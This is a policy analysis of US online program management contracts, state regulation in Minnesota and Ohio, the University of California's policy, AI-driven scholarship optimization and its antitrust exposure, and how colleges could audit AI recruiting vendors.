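OPM contracts can run for a decade or longer, and about two-thirds of them involve more than $2 million a year in shared revenue. Sun and Turner, from a University of Louisville team, report in *Which OPM Contract Terms Should Concern Campus Leaders and Why?* that fewer than half of the heads of online learning they spoke with felt confident about drafting a strong contract. Some said their university's lawyers knew little about OPMs. The paper uses examples from 48 contracts to show which wording a university should avoid and which it should ask for.

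Some clauses make the OPM the university's exclusive partner. The most restrictive example barred the university from hiring another OPM or starting similar programs itself. If a business school signed such a contract, the engineering school might be unable to open an online degree in project management. A milder version let the university go elsewhere only after its OPM had turned down the work.

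Sun and Turner prefer a contract that leaves both sides free to work with others. They think the OPM is unlikely to build a direct competitor, because it earns money when the university's own program does well. The University of Southern California's (USC's) experience suggests otherwise, since 2U ran cheaper social work degrees for other universities while USC's program struggled to find applicants.

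Some contracts also forbid the department that signed from discussing the terms with the rest of the university. Two departments can then hire the same company on very different terms without knowing it. Sun and Turner found such a difference between two universities' contracts with the same OPM. One reduced the company's payment only when students withdrew, while the other also reduced it for scholarships and other discounts. They conclude that an OPM may leave discounts out of the calculation unless the university asks to include them.

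Leaving an OPM can be expensive for a university. Under many contracts, after the partnership ends, the company keeps collecting its share of tuition from students it recruited, in some cases for as long as they stay enrolled. If 200 students in a $50,000 degree program still owe half of their tuition when a contract with a 50 percent share ends, the university would pay the company another $2.5 million for a period in which the company provides no services. The company could fairly argue that it has not yet recovered the money it spent recruiting those students.

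Sun and Turner would limit these payments to services the company still provides to the remaining students, and would end them after one and a half times the program's normal length, or three years for a two-year degree. Ending a contract early can cost much more. New America puts USC's payment to leave its 2U contract at about $25 million, while the Washington Monthly reported $40 million.

Students can also suffer when a contract ends. Many of the 48 contracts did not guarantee that students could still use the courses they needed to graduate. One let them finish only the courses they were already taking. Another let the OPM close a program with low enrollment after brief notice. Sun and Turner recommend that contracts guarantee access until students finish and let the university leave if the company performs badly or recruits unqualified students.

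The researchers also warn about contracts that renew automatically, because a university that misses the renewal date loses its best chance to renegotiate. They suggest a clause that reopens the terms when the OPM changes owners. With such a clause, Keypath's American partners could have renegotiated when Risepoint took over their contracts in August 2026.

Most contracts measured the OPM's performance only by enrollment, and the targets rarely required that recruits be prepared for the work. Fewer than 30 percent required regular financial reports, so many universities could not tell how the OPM spent its share. Some contracts also let the OPM control recruiters' scripts or use prospective students' information to promote other colleges.

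### Minnesota's ban on tuition shares

Minnesota's law grew out of the dispute over St. Cloud State University's contract with Risepoint. Faculty unions drew up a list of demands, and ending tuition shares was at the top. According to New America, Risepoint registered seven lobbyists, an unusually large number for a higher education bill, but the House initially passed the bill 100 to 32.

Minnesota's *Requirements Related to Online Program Management Companies* (Minnesota Statutes, section 135A.195) applies to contracts between public colleges and for-profit companies that provide a bundle of services, including recruitment and marketing, for fully online courses or programs. Such a contract may not pay the company a percentage of the program's revenue or fees. It also may not give the company rights to professors' intellectual property, or the power to decide admissions requirements, grading,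 curriculum or faculty appointments.

The college's governing board must review each contract and may approve it only if it complies. The company must disclose its role each time it recruits or advertises, and the college must approve every message in advance. The approval requirement probably rules out the contracts that treated marketing materials as approved if the university did not respond within 10 days.

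Colleges must also report to the legislature each year, comparing actual enrollment and revenue with the initial projections. The reports must cover student complaints and whether the programs compete with similar ones, and from 2026 they include how many students stay and finish. These reports could supply some of the evidence on student outcomes that researchers have lacked.

The law does not cover private colleges and only requests that the University of Minnesota comply, so it is mandatory only for the state's other public college system. It also defines tuition sharing as a percentage of revenue or fees, so a company that would have taken half of $10,000 in tuition could instead ask for $5,000 per student and earn the same amount. The federal ban on enrollment-based pay would still apply, but the fee might qualify for its exception for bundled services. A court might treat the $5,000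 as a percentage of tuition, but the law's wording is unclear on this.

According to *Act Summary* (Hopkins, 2024), the law took effect on July 1, 2024, for contracts signed on or after that date. An amendment normally counts as a contract, so adding a program to an old agreement would bring it under the new rules. Late in the process, legislators exempted amendments that add or remove programs if the original contract was signed by July 1, 2023. St. Cloud State can therefore add programs to its 2021 agreement and keep paying a share of tuition.

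The exemption expires on July 1, 2028, the year St. Cloud State's seven-year agreement is due to end. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4472* (2026), a bill introduced in March, proposed making the exemption permanent. The bill's title refers only to reporting and marketing requirements, but the exemption covers the whole section, including the ban on tuition shares.

### Ohio's disclosure law

Ohio acted after Eastern Gateway Community College collapsed in 2024. The college had hired the company Student Resource Center to run a "free" college program for union members, and enrollment rose from 20,000 to 40,000. Federal officials investigated whether the college was charging students with Pell Grants more to subsidize the others. The Century Foundation blames problems in the outsourced program for the closure. Minding the Campus' *Ohio Bill Threatens Online Higher Education* (2025) casts some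 doubt on this, noting that Student Resource Center, unlike most OPMs, also helped administer financial aid, and that the college seems to have supervised this poorly.

The governor's first draft of Ohio's state budget, House Bill 96, was much stricter than the final law. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Main Operating Appropriations Bill* compares the versions. The draft would have required private nonprofit colleges to get approval from the state's chancellor of higher education before signing a contract with an online program manager, and the chancellor could have required the same review of public colleges' contracts. The chancellor could also have canceled a contract that broke state standards, and the college would then have had to offer current students free replacement teaching or a full refund.

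Minding the Campus objected that even a tiny contract would need approval and that a cancelled one could stop a college from enrolling new students. It also opposed letting the state judge a private college's curriculum. It proposed regulating only vendors that administer financial aid, and only when the contract is large relative to the college's budget. The House dropped the approval and cancellation powers for private nonprofit colleges and instead asked them to try to give the chancellor 30 days' notice of a contract. The Senate then dropped the notice request and removed the powers over public colleges as well. It added a rule on financial aid but applied it to contracts of any size.

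Ohio's final law took effect on September 30, 2025. In the Ohio Revised Code, *Section 3333.0420* (2025) covers public colleges, *Section 1713.032* (2025) covers private nonprofit colleges, and *Section 3332.22* (2025) covers for-profit career schools. All three require a college to state on its online degree websites that it uses an OPM, and to make the company identify itself when it serves students. The company may not control, administer or make decisions about student financial aid. Colleges may still pay the company a share of tuition, and these sections contain no penalties.

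Ohio Revised Code's *Standards for certificate of authorization* (2025) applies the reporting rule only to private colleges that need the chancellor's authorization, although the Century Foundation describes the rule as covering all colleges. The law also exempts private nonprofit colleges' OPM contracts from public records requests, so the chancellor may learn that such a college has an OPM, but students and reporters have no right to see the terms.

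### The California audit and the university's policy

California's rules came from an audit. The California State Auditor's *University of California* (2024) identified 51 OPM contracts in the university system and examined the 30 held by five campuses, including Berkeley and UCLA. None involved undergraduate education, and half were for non-degree courses, such as coding bootcamps, that OPMs taught under the university's name.

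All five campuses had given prospective students incomplete or misleading information about these courses. According to New America's summary of the audit, 10 of 20 program websites had outdated, unverified or misleading claims about jobs and pay. One Berkeley page cited a federal agency's forecast that digital marketing jobs would grow 20 percent in a decade, but that agency publishes no forecast for that job. Only half of the more than 330 students surveyed knew that an OPM, rather than the university, was in charge of instruction.

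The contracts broadly fit the federal exception for bundled services, though a UCLA contract for an online master's in healthcare administration also paid the OPM a bonus that rose with tuition revenue. UCLA's program director said that enrollment was limited and that UCLA made all admissions decisions, but the contract set no cap. A federal education official declined to give the auditor an opinion on whether such a bonus was lawful.

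Berkeley's continuing education unit could not verify the payments it received from OPMs. Its contract with one OPM entitled it to 20 percent of the revenue collected, but it received 14 percent in 2021–22. Some of the gap may have been due to the timing of students' payment plans, which made the exact shortfall impossible to calculate. The unit has since set up a process to check what each OPM pays it.

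The California State Auditor recommended that the university discourage tuition shares and bonuses for companies that recruit graduate and continuing education students, as it already did for undergraduates. The university refused in 2025, according to the auditor's *Audit Recommendations Disclosure*. Its interim policy that June kept the federal exceptions, which On EdTech's *Friday Follow Up* welcomed as "needed sanity."

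The university then partly changed its position. Its final policy (University of California, 2026) took effect on July 22. It discourages tuition shares but allows those that meet the federal conditions. It also requires campuses to review marketing materials and course listings every year. The auditor had criticized the interim version on both points. In November 2025, Berkeley's faculty leaders raised concerns about sharing student data with outside companies, according to the UC Academic Senate. The final policy requires OPM contracts to follow the university's existing rules on student privacy.

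The policy's wording on tuition shares is confusing. It lists them among payments allowed only if the company does no recruiting, but the federal exception exists for companies that do recruit. The letter accompanying the University of California's interim policy indicated that some tuition shares would remain available, so the university probably did not intend to ban them for recruiters.

| | Minnesota (2024) | Ohio (2025) | University of California (2026) |
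|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges covered | Public colleges; the University of Minnesota is only asked to comply | Public, private nonprofit and for-profit | All of its campuses |
| Tuition shares | Banned in new contracts | Allowed | Discouraged |
| Who approves the contract | Governing board | No special approval | No special approval |
| What students learn | The company's role, whenever it recruits or advertises | That the program uses an OPM, and who the company is | Whether an OPM supplies the instructor |
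| Regular checks | Annual report to the legislature | Some private colleges disclose contracts to the state each year | Annual campus review |
| What the OPM may not decide | Admissions requirements, curriculum, grading and faculty appointments | Financial aid | Follows the accreditor's guidance |

Bills to regulate OPMs failed in California in 2019 and New Jersey in 2022, according to Whiteboard Advisors, an education consulting firm. The Century Foundation and the Student Borrower Protection Center have written a model state law that goes further than Minnesota's or Ohio's. It would cover every type of college, ban tuition shares, require colleges to file their contracts with the state, and impose penalties. It would also stop OPM employees from using college logos and email addresses.

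### What has changed so far

It is hard to identify a college that has switched to fee-for-service because of these rules. Minnesota had few contracts to change, since only two of its public universities worked with Risepoint in mid-2024, both under contracts that predate the law. Colleges whose OPM contracts all predate the law do not have to file annual reports, so the legislature may not have received any. The state college system separately ordered St. Cloud State to report its enrollment and revenue.

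In California, eight of the 30 contracts the auditor examined had expired or ended by May 2024. That was before the audit came out, so the university's policy cannot have been the cause.

The industry's main objection is that colleges will lose start-up capital. Risepoint's representatives told Minnesota legislators that fee-for-service was not a workable alternative. Some university officials partly agree. Berkeley's OPM for an online data science degree advanced the university $25,000 a month in the first year, or $300,000 in all, and the dean of Berkeley's graduate division said this made the program feasible. The management dean at UC Davis said the school could not have offered its online MBA without an OPM. Both deans were defending contracts their universities had signed, but the costs they described are real.

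Nathan Coulter, the Minnesota legislator who worked on the ban, answered that a college paying a tuition share cannot know what it will owe. A set price is easier to budget for. Minnesota's law does not appear to stop a company from lending a college start-up money for a fixed repayment, but the college would then owe the money even if few students enrolled. Under a tuition share, the company bears that risk. The risk matters most to a college already short of cash, as St. Cloud State was.

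Southwest Minnesota State University, the other public university working with Risepoint, objected instead that the ban could put the state's public universities at a disadvantage, because private colleges and out-of-state universities can still recruit Minnesotans through OPMs paid with tuition shares. A law covering every college in the state would solve only part of that problem, since it would not apply to out-of-state universities.

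### Would the definitions include an AI vendor?

Suppose a vendor sells a college an AI recruiting agent and a chatbot that answers enrolled students' questions, both for an online MBA. The vendor is a private, for-profit company selling a bundle of services, as Minnesota's definition requires. The services must also "develop, deliver, or provide" the online program. The chatbot arguably helps deliver the MBA, but the recruiting agent only recruits students for it. The services must also include both recruitment and marketing, and a vendor that only calls people who have already inquired could argue that it does no marketing.

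Minnesota's law therefore probably does not cover this vendor unless it also helps with teaching and advertising. A narrow reading is supported because the bill's supporters worded the definition to exclude ordinary suppliers such as Anthology, which sells course software. If the law does not cover the vendor, only the federal ban would stop a college from paying it a percentage of tuition.

Ohio's definition is easier to meet. It covers any entity, other than a college, that provides marketing and recruitment plus "at least one additional service", such as technology, in support of an online degree. The chatbot would count as the additional service, so the vendor is probably an OPM if its agent's work amounts to marketing as well as recruiting. A vendor that sold only the agent could argue that its technology is the recruiting service, not an additional one. The definition also excludes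 vendors that recruit only for campus degrees or non-degree short courses.

An AI vendor that counts as an OPM in Ohio would have to identify itself to students by company name, but it would not have to disclose that the caller is software. It also could not make decisions about student financial aid. Unlike the federal regulation on recruiter pay, Ohio's wording is not limited to federal aid, so it appears to include a college's own scholarships. A recruiting vendor could probably still recommend scholarship amounts, but if staff approved every recommendation automatically, the state could argue that the vendor controlled the aid.

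A company that does only AI-search optimization or only aid optimization falls outside both states' laws because it does no recruiting. An AI supplier that an OPM hires also falls outside them, because both definitions require an agreement with the college itself.

The University of California's definition covers contractors whose services enable colleges to offer online educational content. It lists marketing and recruitment as possible services but does not require recruiting. A company that sells an AI recruiting agent for an online master's degree would probably count, and an AI-search agency that promotes the same degree might too. A firm that models scholarships for on-campus students would not count.

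## What harms can AI optimization cause that online program managers did not?

Aid optimization can raise the price an individual student pays even if no one earns a commission or tells the student anything false. It could also weaken the competition that keeps scholarships generous, since a single vendor may advise hundreds of colleges that compete for the same students. The rules that grew out of disputes over online program managers (OPMs) do little about either harm. The evidence so far is stronger for higher individual prices than for weaker competition.

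### How a model chooses a scholarship

The vendor, or the college itself, first builds a model from data on the college's past applicants. The data usually include grades, test scores, family finances, home address and the aid the college offered, and often signs of interest such as campus visits and opened emails. The model estimates how likely a new applicant is to enroll at any aid amount.

The next step is to choose the awards. Suppose tuition is $40,000, and the model estimates that an admitted student has a 60 percent chance of enrolling with a $15,000 scholarship and a 70 percent chance with $20,000.

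| Scholarship | Student pays | Chance of enrolling | Expected net tuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $25,000 | 60 percent | $15,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 70 percent | $14,000 |

A model tuned to maximize net tuition would choose the smaller award. The larger award would bring in more only if it raised the chance of enrolling above 75 percent. If the college offered the smaller award to 100 such students, it would enroll 60 instead of 70 and collect $1.5 million instead of $1.4 million. Each of the 60 would pay $5,000 more than under the larger award. A model tuned to maximize enrollment would choose the larger award, $20,000, unless the scholarship budget ran out.

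A second student with the same grades and family income has a 30 percent chance of enrolling with a $15,000 award and a 50 percent chance with a $20,000 award. The expected net tuition is $7,500 with the smaller award and $10,000 with the larger one, so this student gets the extra $5,000. The two students differ only in how much the money would sway them, perhaps because the first was already interested enough to tour the campus and open every email.

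Alex Engler described this process in 2021 in Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*. At the time, most colleges and their consultants compared a few award plans by hand. A simple plan might give $5,000 to the bottom third of applicants by grades and test scores, $10,000 to the middle third and $15,000 to the top. An optimization algorithm can compare thousands of plans within limits the college sets, such as a total budget and a maximum award.

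University of Washington researchers tried such an algorithm on scholarships for out-of-state students at a large public university. Aulck (2019), in *Leveraging large-scale educational data to examine the freshman experience using machine learning*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best solutions found so far. It worked with 1,000 award plans at a time and favored those with the highest predicted enrollment. Each plan sorted students into 20 groups by academic record and gave stronger groups at least as much money as weaker ones.

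The yield, the share of admitted students who enroll, rose from 12.1 to 14.8 percent for out-of-state students. The university had already been using a consulting company's model, so this was an improvement on earlier optimization. However, the researchers compared the new yield with those of previous years, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

According to Engler, the new plan lowered aid disbursements and created an award worth only 4 to 8 percent of tuition. Some students who received that award might otherwise have received nothing, so the new award alone does not show that students were worse off.

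### What smaller scholarships may do to students

Engler estimated that at least 700 American colleges were using enrollment algorithms and argued that the algorithms could add to student debt, lower graduation rates and treat some groups unfairly. His report is five years old, and he acknowledged that colleges and vendors do not publish the data needed to confirm these harms.

If the first student in the example above borrows the missing $5,000 every year, they will owe $20,000 more after four years, before interest. A student who drops out may owe much of that without a degree.

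Engler cites a study in which an extra $1,000 of merit aid raised a student's odds of graduating by about 0.9 percent. An extra $1,000 of unsubsidized loans lowered low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5 percent. If the effect of merit aid is proportional, losing $5,000 of it would lower the odds by only 4 or 5 percent. Replacing that aid with loans looks much more harmful for a low-income student, although some of the loans' apparent effect may arise because students who borrow heavily have less family money to fall back on.

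AI optimization could also produce racial bias in financial aid. The algorithm gives money to the students it expects the money to sway. Suppose an extra $5,000 raises the chance of enrolling by 10 percentage points in one group and by 4 in another, because the second group needs far more than $5,000 to afford the college. The algorithm will send the money to the first group. If the second group is mostly Black, the college would be giving Black applicants less aid because they need more. Engler presents this as a possibility and says that only an audit of a college's own data and model could establish it. Civil rights law already prohibits discrimination by colleges that receive federal money, so existing law covers this harm best.

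Vendors' own claims support the idea that the models hold down aid. The vendor Othot said its analytics helped the New Jersey Institute of Technology enroll 173 more freshmen without a matching rise in scholarships. EAB took credit for a 33 percent increase in net tuition at a client whose discounts fell from about 22 to 16 percent of tuition. Companies choose their best results for advertisements, so these cases do not show what happens at a typical client.

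Private nonprofit colleges gave discounts averaging more than half the price in 2024–25, according to the trade publication Government Technology, so the spread of these models has not stopped colleges from discounting heavily. But an average can hide large differences, and a college can raise its list price and its scholarships together.

Newer research has not settled what happens to students after they enroll. Ondrus and De (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning*, studied awards at an Alberta polytechnic with about 35,000 students, but they too set out to measure yield. The University of Washington researchers' conference paper, *Increasing Enrollment by Optimizing Scholarship Allocations Using Machine Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (2020), focused on enrollment, as its title indicates. Testing Engler's argument properly would require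 following similar students who received larger and smaller awards until they graduated or dropped out.

### How vendors and colleges reply

Colleges have good reasons to predict enrollment. They must plan housing and courses, and most depend on tuition. The average college's yield fell by nearly 15 percentage points between 2007 and 2017, to 33.7 percent, which made it harder to predict how many admitted students would enroll. A college that discounts tuition too much may have to close, which also hurts students.

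The industry's main defense is that its tools are neutral, because a college can use them to enroll more low-income students or fewer, and its president and board decide which. In New America's *The Story the Enrollment Management Industry Likes to Tell* (2021), Stephen Burd counters that the companies helped define the goals colleges pursue, and that they sell their products by telling presidents their colleges may not survive without them.

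The defense describes the mathematics correctly, since nothing in the technique forces a college to chase revenue. Shao and colleagues, for example, describe an admissions optimizer that maximizes predicted four-year graduation while requiring that at least 40 percent of the class come from the local region. But the products come with default settings. According to Engler, Othot's default was to minimize scholarship aid while maintaining enrollment. A busy aid office may never change a default, so a vendor that sets one has some responsibility for the result.

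Colleges also say they don't automatically follow the software's recommendations. Georgia Nugent, a former president of Kenyon College and Illinois Wesleyan University, said her institutions "didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said" when a recommendation conflicted with their values. That is one president's account, but it fits consultants' descriptions of the work, in which staff can adjust individual offers.

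### One vendor and many rival colleges

EAB says its aid products can use up to 200 variables and draw on data from more than 350 clients. Ruffalo Noel Levitz, its main competitor, has more than 1,900 clients for services ranging from financial aid to fundraising. These figures come from *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), a news article that the House Judiciary Committee republished.

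Rival colleges could easily share a vendor, and the effect on prices depends on how the vendor uses what it knows. Suppose a student will attend one of two similar colleges, each charging $40,000. If both offer the same scholarship, the student is equally likely to choose either. If one offers $20,000 and the other $15,000, the student has a 70 percent chance of choosing the more generous one.

| Offers | Expected net tuition for each college | What the student pays |
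|---|---|---|
| Both offer $15,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| One offers $20,000, the other $15,000 | $14,000 and $7,500 | $20,000 or $25,000 |
| Both offer $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Each college does better by offering $20,000, whatever the other does, so competition should lead both to offer it. If a shared model instead kept both at $15,000, each college would gain $2,500 on average and the student would pay $5,000 more.

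Sharing a vendor would not be enough to produce this result, because a vendor that tuned each college's model only for that college would tell both to offer $20,000. Competition would weaken if the vendor tuned one model to maximize its clients' combined revenue, or used one college's planned offers to advise another. The usual method, as Engler describes it, does neither, since a model learns from one college's past applicants. EAB refers to data from hundreds of clients, which suggests that it may pool some data, but does not show that the pooled data affects its scholarship recommendations.

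Similar models could also hurt some students without coordination. If every vendor's model finds that graduates of a certain high school rarely turn down a college over price, many colleges may offer them little. These students would have no better offer to bargain with. Engler calls this risk "vendor herding," noting that a handful of companies dominate the market and describe their methods in much the same way.

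OPMs also worked for rival colleges, but they did not create this risk. The cheaper social work degrees that 2U ran for other universities competed with the University of Southern California's, but 2U did not calculate each student's offer.

### The Judiciary Committees' letters

On October 1, 2025, the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and their antitrust subcommittees wrote to EAB, Ruffalo Noel Levitz, the College Board, Oracle and the software company Ellucian. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit competition on price. In the letter to EAB, the chairmen argued that colleges can break antitrust law without speaking to one another, and that those knowingly using a common pricing formula through an outside company are "likely violating the antitrust laws" (House and Senate Judiciary Committees, 2025).

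The chairmen gave the companies two weeks to describe each product, the purpose of its algorithms and the data behind them, and to list the colleges that use it. Nobody outside the companies knows the answers. Antitrust lawyers quoted in the republished article wanted to know how the products use data from several hundred colleges to make recommendations, and whether they do so during the admissions season.

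The letters made no specific accusations against the companies. Their strongest language, about extracting "one more dollar from one last family," came from press coverage of the industry. There is also evidence that colleges compete fiercely on price. In 2019 a Justice Department settlement ended rules that had discouraged colleges from pursuing students who had committed elsewhere. Some colleges, including Syracuse University, now offer these students six-figure discounts.

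The committees do not appear to have published any findings from the letters in 2026. The inquiry grew out of an earlier one into Ivy League prices, which led to a subpoena for Harvard. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accused the Republicans of using investigative powers on President Trump's behalf, according to Harvard Magazine's *House Judiciary Committee Subpoenas Harvard Over Tuition Costs* (2025). That partisan split may make legislation less likely, but it does not resolve the question about pooled data.

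### The price-fixing suits against colleges

Courts have applied antitrust law to financial aid for decades. The Justice Department sued nine universities in the early 1990s for sharing aid information and agreeing on packages for individual students. Most settled, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fought the case and settled later (Gringer, 2025, *Higher Ed Sector Must Adapt as Antitrust Scrutiny Intensifies*). Congress then allowed colleges that admitted students without regard to financial need to discuss common principles for measuring it. The exemption expired in 2022.

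*Corzo v. Brown University* concerns the group that used this exemption, the 568 Presidents Group. Its members developed a shared method, the Consensus Approach, for calculating how much a family could pay. Former students sued in 2022, alleging that the method reduced aid and that some members had considered applicants' finances in admissions.

On January 12, 2026, the judge refused to end the case before trial. He held that a jury could find an illegal agreement without an explicit contract to fix prices, according to *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities’ Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026) by LCW, a law firm that advises schools. The evidence was that the universities had written common principles together, expected members to follow them and monitored whether they did.

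Judge Kennelly's June 1 ruling, *Order on Motion for Class Certification* (2026), records that 12 of the 17 defendants had settled, leaving students $220 million after legal fees. More than 74,000 people had filed claims. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Berger Montague (2026), their expert put total damages at $685 million. Antitrust law would triple that amount.

Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania are still fighting the lawsuit, objecting that the expert's statistical model treated some students who paid no tuition as overcharged. On August 24, 2026, an appeals court agreed to consider whether the judge had examined that expert evidence closely enough, according to Yona's *Five Remaining Elite Universities Granted Appeal of Class Certification*. The judge has postponed the trial in the meantime, according to Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed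 As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*.

The appeal matters for aid optimization because a class action needs evidence of harm that most of the class shares. Such evidence is already hard to provide when colleges use one formula for need. It would be harder to provide if software had calculated a separate price for each student, since some may have received larger awards than they would have without the software.

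In a second suit, two students accused 40 private universities and the College Board of conspiring to count the income of divorced or separated parents who do not have custody. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case in September 2025 and called the allegations of an agreement "conclusory and lacking in plausibility," according to Bloomberg Law's *College Board, Universities Escape Financial Aid Conspiracy Suit* (2025). Law360's *Hansen et al v. Northwestern University et al* (2025) reports that the students could have amended their complaint but dropped the suit a month later.

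Ellis also noted that the students had not alleged that the universities exchanged internal methods for deciding aid, shared planned offers or adopted exactly the same formula (quoted in Briefly's *Judge dismisses tuition price fixing lawsuit*). If a vendor pooled its clients' confidential data, plaintiffs might be able to allege some of those facts. Colleges whose vendor kept each client's data separate would look much more like the 40 universities that won.

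Judges have reached different conclusions about organizations that connect colleges. In August 2026, a Massachusetts judge let a suit over early-decision admissions continue against 32 colleges but dismissed the Common Application, an application platform, and two other intermediaries, according to a statement by the Common Application's lawyers at Steptoe (2026). In Pennsylvania, a judge has allowed claims that the Law School Admission Council conspired with law schools to fix application fees (Law360's *Law School Admission Council Can't Escape Fee-Fixing Suit*). An aid vendor therefore cannot assume that a court will dismiss it from a similar suit.

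### The RealPage comparison

One court ruling the chairmen cited in a footnote concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Landlords gave it private data about their leases, and the software used data from competing buildings in its recommendations. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let renters' claims proceed. The chairmen quote his view that there was "persuasive evidence of horizontal agreement," since each landlord handed over data knowing its competitors would do the same.

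The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. The company agreed to settle with the department in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' private data to set current rents. RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old, and it must accept a monitor. Landlords, including the largest, Greystar, agreed to pay more than $140 million in the renters' case.

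Applied to colleges, these terms would let a vendor learn from earlier admissions seasons but keep rivals' current offers out of its recommendations. Even the previous season's data might be too new, because an offer accepted in May is only about ten months old when colleges send awards the following March.

The comparison between RealPage and aid vendors has limits. The government alleged that RealPage pressed landlords to accept its recommendations, and there is no similar evidence about aid vendors. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued over pricing software used in Las Vegas. The hotels had licensed the software separately, and the guests' case did not rest on pooled confidential data. Whether a vendor pooled such data would probably also be the central fact in a case against an aid vendor.

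### Why OPM rules miss the price, and which laws might reach it

Suppose a vendor charges a college a flat $200,000 a year, its model recommends the $15,000 scholarship, and the college's offer letter states the amount correctly. The incentive compensation ban does not apply because the fee does not depend on enrollment, though it is unsettled whether the ban would cover a fee based on added net tuition. The misrepresentation rules do not apply because the letter is true. The Minnesota and Ohio laws on OPMs do not cover the vendor because it does no recruiting, so the student would still pay the extra $5,000.

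New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025 after a retailers' group lost a court challenge, requires sellers to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A scholarship offer that an algorithm bases on a student's grades, address and email habits looks like such a price. A college could argue that it charges everyone the same tuition and that a scholarship is a gift.

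A college may also have a simpler defense, because the New York law exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. Parts of that act apply to colleges because they handle student loans, but whether the exemption protects a college's scholarship offers is untested. Even if the New York law did apply, students would receive a notice about the algorithm, but the notice would not lower what they pay.

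Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 325, an antitrust law, has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The definition covers software that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Unlike New York's separate ban on certain rent-setting software, the law is not limited to housing. It could cover an aid vendor that pooled data from rival colleges, but probably not one that used only each client's own records.

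The California law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. They must still describe a plausible agreement, which the suit against the 40 universities failed to do. Applicants can see the offers they receive, but not whether the colleges share a vendor or what that vendor does with the data.

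## What would a college or an auditor need in order to supervise an AI vendor?

A college could supervise an AI recruiter more closely than most colleges supervised their online program managers (OPMs), because software can keep a record of every conversation. The college needs a contract that gives it those records and states how the vendor earns its money and what it tunes its system to increase. Colorado and the European Union have passed AI laws that cover software used in admissions decisions, but these laws do little about ordinary recruiting calls.

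### Seven requirements

The table lists seven things a college should obtain and the failure that makes each one necessary.

| Requirement | What went wrong with OPMs and other recruiters |
|---|---|
| A list of vendors that touch recruiting or aid | Colleges did not tell auditors about their OPMs |
| The full payment terms | "Flat fees" hid commissions |
| The optimization target | Grand Canyon kept enrollment quotas out of its pay plan |
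| Prompts and scripts | Some contracts let the OPM control recruiters' scripts |
| Conversation logs | Most complaints of high-pressure calls remained unproven |
| Data rights | Some OPMs could use a student's information to promote other colleges |
| A way to leave | USC paid tens of millions of dollars to end its 2U contract |

Auditors already check recruiters' contracts and pay for compliance with the incentive compensation ban, so the first two requirements fit their existing work. Privacy law sets some limits on data, but a college would have to write most of the other five into its contracts. Sun and Turner say many of the terms they recommend for OPM contracts also suit other kinds of outsourcing.

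### Finding the vendors and checking the bills

To identify a college's recruiting vendors, an auditor would do better to start with payment records and the accounts that outside companies use to reach the college's data than to ask for a list, which depends on the memory of whoever answers. An AI recruiting agent needs phone numbers or email addresses, and a financial aid model needs applicants' records, so the college's IT staff can usually find their connections to its data. An AI-search agency that works only on public web pages may appear only in the payment records.

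A college may still have trouble finding all the AI it uses. The American Council on Education and EDUCAUSE, an association for college technology staff, interviewed 12 technology and procurement officials for *AI Procurement in Higher Education* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025). The article warns that vendors may add AI to existing products without telling colleges, and that some employees bypass the purchasing office by paying with a credit card. A vendor may also rent its language model from one company and its synthetic voice from another, so the college's list should include these suppliers and the student data each one receives.

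To check the payment terms, the auditor needs the contract, its amendments, and several years of invoices with the formula behind each one, which the Department of Education Office of Inspector General has warned may be missing. The vendor's software logs make part of this check easier. If a vendor bills $36,000 for 12,000 completed calls at $3 each, its logs should contain 12,000 calls that meet the contract's definition. If the bill instead rises and falls with the number of booked appointments, the college may be paying a banned commission.

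According to EDUCAUSE Review, vendors often negotiate prices privately and require confidentiality, which makes it hard for colleges to compare prices. A confidentiality clause should at least exempt auditors and regulators.

### Checking what the vendor optimizes

A college can ask for a written statement of the optimization target, but an auditor should also look at the data the college sends back to the vendor. A vendor that never learns who enrolled cannot tune its agent directly for enrollment, though it might tune for appointments or transfers. If the vendor receives enrollment data, the auditor can ask for the results of its script tests and check which measure the vendor used to pick the winning script.

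The incentive compensation ban does not cover optimization targets, so the college has to set its own standard. It could, for example, require the vendor to reject any script that raises enrollment but also raises the rate of false statements or requests to stop calling.

An aid optimization model is easier to examine than an aid committee's decisions because an auditor can rerun it. The auditor can put last year's applicants through the model twice, once to maximize net tuition and once to maximize enrollment, and see whose scholarships shrink.

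Prompts and scripts show what the vendor told the software to do. They may reveal an instruction to call every scholarship deadline final, but they cannot show everything a model learned in training. Vendors will reasonably object that prompts are trade secrets and easy to copy, but they can show the prompts to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The auditor does not need the model's source code or its weights, the numbers set during training.

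### Transcripts and test calls

Complete transcripts are the biggest advantage of supervising an AI vendor rather than a human sales floor. An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no false statements can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the calls contain one. At five minutes per transcript, this takes 25 hours. One percent of 10,000 calls is still 100 students, so the auditor should also search every transcript for risky subjects such as deadlines, credit transfer and professional licenses.

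The college should receive the transcripts as the calls happen, so the vendor cannot delete or edit them later. Some states require everyone on a call to consent to a recording, and the agent can ask for consent when it discloses that it is AI.

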